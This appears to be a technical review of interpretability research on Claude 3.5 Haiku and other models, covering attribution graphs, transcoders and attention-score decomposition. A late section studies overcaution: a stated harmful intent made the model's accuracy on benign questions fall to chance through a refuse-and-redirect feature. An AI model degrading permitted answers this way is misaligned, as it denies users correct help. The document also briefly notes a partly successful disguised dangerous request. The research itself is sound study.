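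Because the graph describes a stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The team tests it by steering features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. An earlier feature's influence on a later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The stand-in predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

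### Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important tests, because the steering procedure automatically makes some internal effects match the graph.

When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It could have memorised the association or first identified the state. The graph contained both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affects the answer.

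Another case suggested that a model can plan a rhyme before writing the line, rather than improvising until it needs one. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words in the middle of the second line as well as its ending. When the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated, either because the CLT lacked the right features or because the model does not always plan.

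The graphs also showed that when the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for the meaning and separate ones for the output language. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language. The replacement features needed six times their usual activation, which suggests that they are only part of the mechanism.

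To measure sharing more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues counted the features active on both a text and its translation and divided by the number active on either. In the September issue of *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee examined why this overlap grows with the length of the text. The model might build a fuller representation as it reads, or longer texts might just accumulate more irrelevant activations. They compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations, and did the same for the last sentences. The last sentences usually shared more features, even though they were on average no longer than the first. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Irrelevant activations should not produce this reversal, so the result supports the explanation that the model's representation becomes more specific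 to the text as context accumulates.

All these cases were selected from those where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### A worked example: the preschool student

Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers correctly that the square root of 27 is 3√3. If a system prompt tells it to be a preschool student, it replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. Kauvar traced this reply in the August issue. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, although the prompt did not mention age or use the word "child". These features activated others for speaking as a child, and these strengthened the "I don't know" response.

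A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed. It was still active when the system prompt specified a graduate student, but the model then answered correctly, so difficulty alone does not produce the reply. The feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answers. When Kauvar increased the feature's activation on that question, the persona became more likely to refuse.

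Kauvar also tested a child-speech feature separately. When asked its age, the model normally says it is an AI, but with this feature at triple strength it said it was five. The reply about the square root therefore seems to depend on both the persona and the difficulty of the question. A further experiment is needed to find out whether the model still works out 3√3 internally before giving the child's answer.

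### A refusal with a hidden cause

The March paper had examined a disguised request for dangerous instructions, which partly succeeded. The April note began by comparing it with a different disguise that failed, which the team had intended as a baseline. Chen and Lindsey expected the model to refuse for the usual reason, that it recognises a request to make something dangerous. But the graph had no features for making the dangerous object, and the refusal seemed to depend mainly on the object itself.

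If that was right, the model should also refuse a harmless safety question in the same disguise. It did, although it answered the question when the wording was plain. Further tests confirmed that the disguise made refusals more likely. The researchers could easily have missed this without the graph, because they had expected the model to refuse the original request.

The graph did not show why the disguise had this effect. Much of the input to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes, which have no inputs, so the researchers could not trace it further. Chen and Lindsey suspect that the disguise resembles jailbreak attempts from the model's training, but they found no feature to support this. Some feature descriptions were also misleading. In the public example texts, one feature seemed specific to the dangerous request, but it also responded to the object's name in usernames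 and slang.

Attribution graphs include only active features, so they also can't show when an answer depends on a feature staying inactive. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found this suppression only by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown person. When they activated the "known answer" features for the unknown person, the model named a seemingly random sport.

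### Lookup tables and sparse mixtures

With simple addition, researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku used one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The last-digit path included a "lookup table" feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

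The lookup tables predict the effects of such changes reasonably well, but they may miss a more general rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers in a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A transcoder would break this single operation into many special cases. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore proposed replacing the MLP layer with a different component, which they call a MOLT:

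f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The factor with φ determines how active transform t is, and it is zero for most transforms on any given input. The matrix U_t V_t then maps the input to an output. A transcoder feature only scales a fixed vector, while the direction of a transform's output can also vary with the input, so one transform could replace many lookup features.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had a significantly lower error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. The smallest MOLT runs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This comparison favours MOLTs somewhat, because one active transform can do far more than one active feature. The team notes that poor tuning may explain why the transcoders stopped improving at the largest scales.

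On the 18-layer model, the researchers compared Jacobians, which describe how each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. The MOLTs' Jacobians matched the original layer's more closely than the transcoders' did, and the transcoders seemed to get worse as they grew. However, the function of a transform is harder to interpret, and some transforms were redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

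After publication, the team learned of a similar design by Oldfield and colleagues, Mixture of Decoders, and added a comparison. Mixture of Decoders uses full-rank transforms that share parameters, while a MOLT uses low-rank transforms that are independent. The team had not yet worked out which approach is better.

### When the replacement works differently

A transcoder can also produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a function that returns the absolute value of each entry of a vector. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two features per entry are enough, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features.

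Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this specific input and produced the whole answer. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. But the original function does not treat that input specially, so a researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly report that the function had memorised it. The conditions are realistic because real training data includes repeated text.

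Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's removed the extra feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models, because superposition probably blurs it.

Another weakness of CLTs is that their features can bypass layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit, in which a CLT represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step connections. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models.

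Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a related effect on a prompt about capital cities. Per-layer transcoders showed a long chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. This kind of error hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it gives more reason to doubt the direct path from Dallas to Austin than the path through Texas.

### From one prompt to every prompt

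An attribution graph explains only one answer, so explaining the model in general would require connections between features that hold for every prompt. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) provides candidate connections, called virtual weights, which researchers calculate from the earlier feature's decoder vectors and the later feature's encoder vector. Many of these weights are noise, because superposition makes unrelated features overlap slightly and appear connected.

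Olah and colleagues studied these "interference weights" in a toy model that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two models trained from different random starting points had similar real connections but unrelated interference weights. In a more complex toy model, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not solve the problem. The team thinks interference may be a fundamental bottleneck for analysing whole models, and avoiding it was a major reason for studying single prompts.

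Turner, Wu and Batson later demonstrated interference weights in a trained one-layer language model. The strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" promoted the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. The helpful weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so removing interference weights does not by itself make even this tiny model easy to understand.

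A cheaper filter, TWERA, weights each connection by how strongly its two features tend to be active together. For a source feature i and a target feature j with virtual weight V_{ij}, it is:

TWERA_{ij} = V_{ij} · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner used this measure to distinguish two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first, but not the second, changed the model's answer about the colour of grass. The second was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about green's code.

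The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify the effective feature in ten groups of similar candidates. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), with random guessing averaging 0.5. With only example texts for each feature, the model scored 0.457, which shows how little the usual example texts reveal about a feature's effects. Adding the connected features improved the score to 0.381, a modest gain on a small test.

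### Replications and extensions

Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme released Circuit Tracer, an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, lets people generate graphs without setting up software. In a joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind counted more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

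The Dallas finding held up in Gemma 2 2B, which used both the path through Texas and a direct one. In tests on GPT-2, CLTs generally captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. The difference was not dramatic, which is useful for small teams because per-layer transcoders need less memory. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, the groups found that shuffling the training data made little difference to final performance, though training was less stable without shuffling. They also report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

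Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about a war that began in a given year of the 1700s. They found neurons that promote end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and traced a prompt about a war that began in 1711.

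Using the CLT, Goodfire found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the mechanism looked less tidy. One of the most influential features strongly favoured end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another contributed only when the start year was 1711, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. Goodfire chose all these features from a single prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might recover a cleaner circuit.

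Later work has made CLTs easier to train and applied transcoders to other kinds of model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs at scale. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to an image-generating diffusion model by replacing its MLPs with 32 transcoders. The transcoders' normalised error was 0.04 to 0.30 in the part of the model that processes the image, compared with at most 0.011 in the part that processes the text prompt. The paper attributes this gap to the image part doing most of the combining of image and text.

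## Attention: explaining where a model looks and why

Attribution graphs are computed with attention frozen, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" token to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show how it selected that token. On many prompts this selection is the crux of the computation, and Kamath and colleagues call the March graphs useless for those prompts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), a paper from outside Anthropic, makes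 the same criticism.

### What a head does, in terms of features

An attention layer has many heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current position, called the query, with the positions available to it, called the keys. If x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at a query and a key position, the head's score for that pair is, apart from a constant scaling factor:

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

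A softmax turns the scores for all key positions into weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then multiplies each key position's vector by a second matrix, W_OV, and adds the results, scaled by the weights, to the query position. W_QK, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them.

This division comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper written before the team could extract features. In his July 2025 note, Olah restated its ideas using three kinds of feature: X, which detects some property; prev(X), which detects that the previous token had that property; and say(X), which promotes outputs that have it. The OV circuit of a copy head turns X into say(X). A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), so in "Aunt Sally" the token "Sally" carries the information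 that "Aunt" came before it.

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Its OV circuit works like a copy head's, and its QK circuit matches X at the query with prev(X) at the key. At the second "Aunt", the head gives a high score to any token that follows an "Aunt" and then promotes "Sally".

The 2021 paper identified copying by the positive eigenvalues of certain matrix products, and Olah's restatement explains why that worked. A copy head's effect on features can be written as a table with X along one side and say(X) along the other. The large positive entries lie roughly on the diagonal, and such a matrix has positive eigenvalues. The note only describes what these circuits should look like and presents no experiments.

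### The search for attention features

Single attention heads may be the wrong units to study, just as single neurons are. In attention superposition, a behaviour is spread over several heads, and no one head shows it clearly. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) reports several attempts to find better units.

Jermyn and colleagues first trained a replacement layer to imitate the original layer's output, using many more heads, each with simple QK and OV circuits. Some of these heads performed induction. Others implemented skip-trigrams, which are rules linking an earlier token and the current one to a likely next token. But the results were always messy. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, the loss had many settings to choose, and the team had no clear measure for comparing versions. They still think the approach can probably work, but they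 turned to simpler experiments.

The most useful of these was the multitoken transcoder, which learns features for information that moves between tokens. An encoder computes the activation zᵢ(p′) of feature i at each source position p′. The feature then moves to position p according to a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns A_h, with learned weights c_{ih}:

mᵢ(p) = Σ_{p′} Σ_h c_{ih} A_h(p, p′) zᵢ(p′)

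A decoder turns the moved activations into a prediction of the layer's output. The team trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model, and many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues limited each transcoder feature to a single head. The transcoder then needed two to four times as many active features (L0) to reach the same error, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They treat this as moderate evidence of attention superposition, which seems right, since a more flexible transcoder would probably do somewhat better even without it. More than a year later, in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

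A second experiment looked for representations that span layers. The team trained SAEs on value vectors, the information that heads read from each position before moving it. One SAE trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features (L0) as two separate SAEs with the same error, so heads in the two layers read much of the same information. This saving could occur even if the heads did unrelated jobs, because both layers read from the residual stream, where many concepts persist for several layers.

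Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain how the patterns arise. To explain this, the team tried QK diagonalisation, in which separate encoders turn a head's query and key vectors into two lists of features. Query feature i interacts only with key feature i, and the softmax of the summed interactions should reproduce the attention pattern.

In the simplest version, each feature reads a single direction on each side. The team struggled to match the attention patterns this way unless many features were active. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and enlarging the dictionary did not help. Those features were often interpretable and matched more than repeated tokens. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables beginning with C or K. The team suspected that single directions were too restrictive and began testing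 features with several dimensions.

### Explaining a score by pairs of features

By 31 July the team had a more direct method. Instead of learning special features for queries and keys, Kamath and colleagues reused features of the residual stream. With aᵢ and a′ⱼ as the activations at the query and key positions, Dᵢ as the decoder vectors, b as the bias and e as the reconstruction error:

x_q = Σᵢ aᵢ Dᵢ + b + e_q

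x_k = Σⱼ a′ⱼ Dⱼ + b + e_k

Substituting these into the score and multiplying out gives:

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (Dᵢᵀ W_QK Dⱼ) + terms containing b or e

Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can rank the pairs by size to find the main reasons for it. The 2024 post *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* had already used the same expansion to calculate how much each pair of features would add to each head's score.

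In an invented example, a feature for "about to name an aunt" has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt". At "Sally", a feature for "name of an aunt" has an activation of 3 and one for "any first name" has an activation of 1. If the first feature's connections to these two are 0.5 and 0.4, the pairs add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the score for "Sally". The error terms add −0.3, which brings the score to 3.5. The only other position, "sad", scores 0.5, so the softmax gives "Sally" about 95% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt" feature, the score for "Sally" would fall to 0.5, and each word would get half the attention.

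The attributions for "Sally" do not explain the score of "sad", which also affects the attention on "Sally". A head may attend to one position mainly because something lowers the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions at every position but have to search for the important ones by hand. The basic formula also leaves out rotary position embeddings, which many models use and which make W_QK depend on the positions of the two tokens.

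### Connecting heads to the graph

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if the head matters for the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading for each graph edge, which is the part of the edge that passes through a particular head. For a source feature s in one layer and a target feature t in the next, the loading of head h is:

a_s a_t (D_tᵀ W_OV D_s) · A_h

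Here W_OV belongs to head h, and A_h is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. In the invented example, suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 3, a "say Sally" feature has an activation of 2, and the OV connection has a strength of 0.4. A head with 95% of its attention on "Sally" has a loading of 3 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 2.28. A head with the same OV connection but only 5% of its attention there has a loading of 0.12.

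This calculation is impractical with cross-layer transcoders because the number of routes through the attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The team therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. Multitoken transcoders or SAEs on attention outputs would also have shortened the routes, but their errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

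Switching from transcoders to SAEs meant losing a main advantage of transcoders, because edges between SAE features again pass through the MLP. The strengths of these edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the output favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Their attention scores came mainly from first-name features at the query matching features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. The two steps resemble Olah's previous-token and induction heads, but they match on meaning as well as exact tokens.

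To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" token only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads start attending to the token when these heads stop. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions for the same effect. Such compensation can make a head look less important than it is when only that head is removed.

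When the model had to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", two matches between features contributed independently to the attention. The "Mary" feature at the query matched the "token after Mary" feature at the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other.

### Choosing an answer

Haiku answered B when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph again showed only that the model had copied the letter. In the QK attributions, "correct answer" features on option B's tokens interacted with features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer and with the query's bias. The interaction with the bias suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer as expected. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had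 recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features cannot be the whole mechanism. If the question comes after the options, the model cannot mark any option as correct while reading it. Yet some Llama 3 models answered more than 90% of questions correctly in either order, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The post concludes that these models mainly use another mechanism, though it acknowledges that one set of heads could serve two mechanisms. It did not test Claude.

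### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku responds when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found some attention heads that respond when the stated colour fits the fruit, which they call concordance heads, and others that respond when it does not, which they call discordance heads. "Banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" had the opposite effect. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the fruit's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

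Lowering a "yellow" feature and raising a "red" one in the query input of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger interventions, possibly because several heads each check a different aspect and all have to agree.

Concordance and discordance heads also seemed to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched "5". Consistent with Olah's eigenvalue argument, the eigenvalues of W_QK tended to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads.

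### When the user states a harmful intent

In November, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used QK attributions to study a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. Guessing would score about the same, whereas a model that always withheld the right answer would score near zero.

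The model usually still represented the right answer. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the other. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option, so the error did not come from a later step reversing a correct choice.

The interference came mainly from a "refuse and redirect" feature at the query, which is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature interacted negatively with harm-detection features at the key, lowering the attention scores there. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features.

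Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is especially good evidence because it ties the effect to attention. The key side is less certain, since suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not reliably help, although raising it on the incorrect option brought accuracy to 81%. The base model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statement, so the behaviour appeared after pretraining. The team does not know which training caused it.

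### From single prompts to whole heads

All these explanations concern particular prompts, and a head may behave differently on other text. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, lets researchers browse a head's attention patterns across a large dataset and calculate attributions for individual token pairs. Luger and colleagues used it to find a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that performs a loose form of induction on rhymes. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound matched a feature for a line break after that sound.

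Another head, which the team already knew for measuring line width, had three unrelated functions. It connected line breaks, the pieces of long words, and the two tokens that make up a year. It attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit, and the attributions for single years had suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999.

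Luger and colleagues also re-examined an answer-selection head and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to attend more generally to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, using separate sets of features for quizzes, sentiment labels and dialogue. This generality could help explain why Llama used nearly the same heads whether the question came first or last. They had examined only a handful of examples and could not yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

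The test of a fourth head was clearer. In 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among four cities of a country, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. But this pattern explained only part of what the head did on ordinary text.

### Use outside Anthropic

Anthropic open-sourced the HeadVis interface. By June 2026, Neuronpedia offered it for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads in total (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

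Neuronpedia had already added attention to its circuit tracer in April, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Users can generate graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention, and see which pairs of query and key features explain each node. The nodes come from Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active units, much as Anthropic's stalled replacement layer was meant to do. Each unit writes in only one direction, so Luger and colleagues expect Lorsa to split a broad behaviour such as copying across many units.

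Not all recent work includes attention in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used Circuit Tracer with frozen patterns.

Other groups have used or adapted the decomposition into feature pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies it to a model whose attention the researchers had first made sparse through further training. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates the average query and key from what is specific to each token. In its example text, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other, which is encouraging because the method relies on reading the top of a ranked list.

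In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that do not, and extract the directions responsible for the difference. The method needs no dictionary or training, but researchers have to know in advance what to look for.

In Llama 3.1 8B, categories such as fruits or animals each took up one direction. To find which box held a named object, the model used the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. These multidimensional features support Anthropic's suspicion that single directions are too restrictive for describing attention. Swapping both the place and identity components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, but part of the attention scores remained unexplained.
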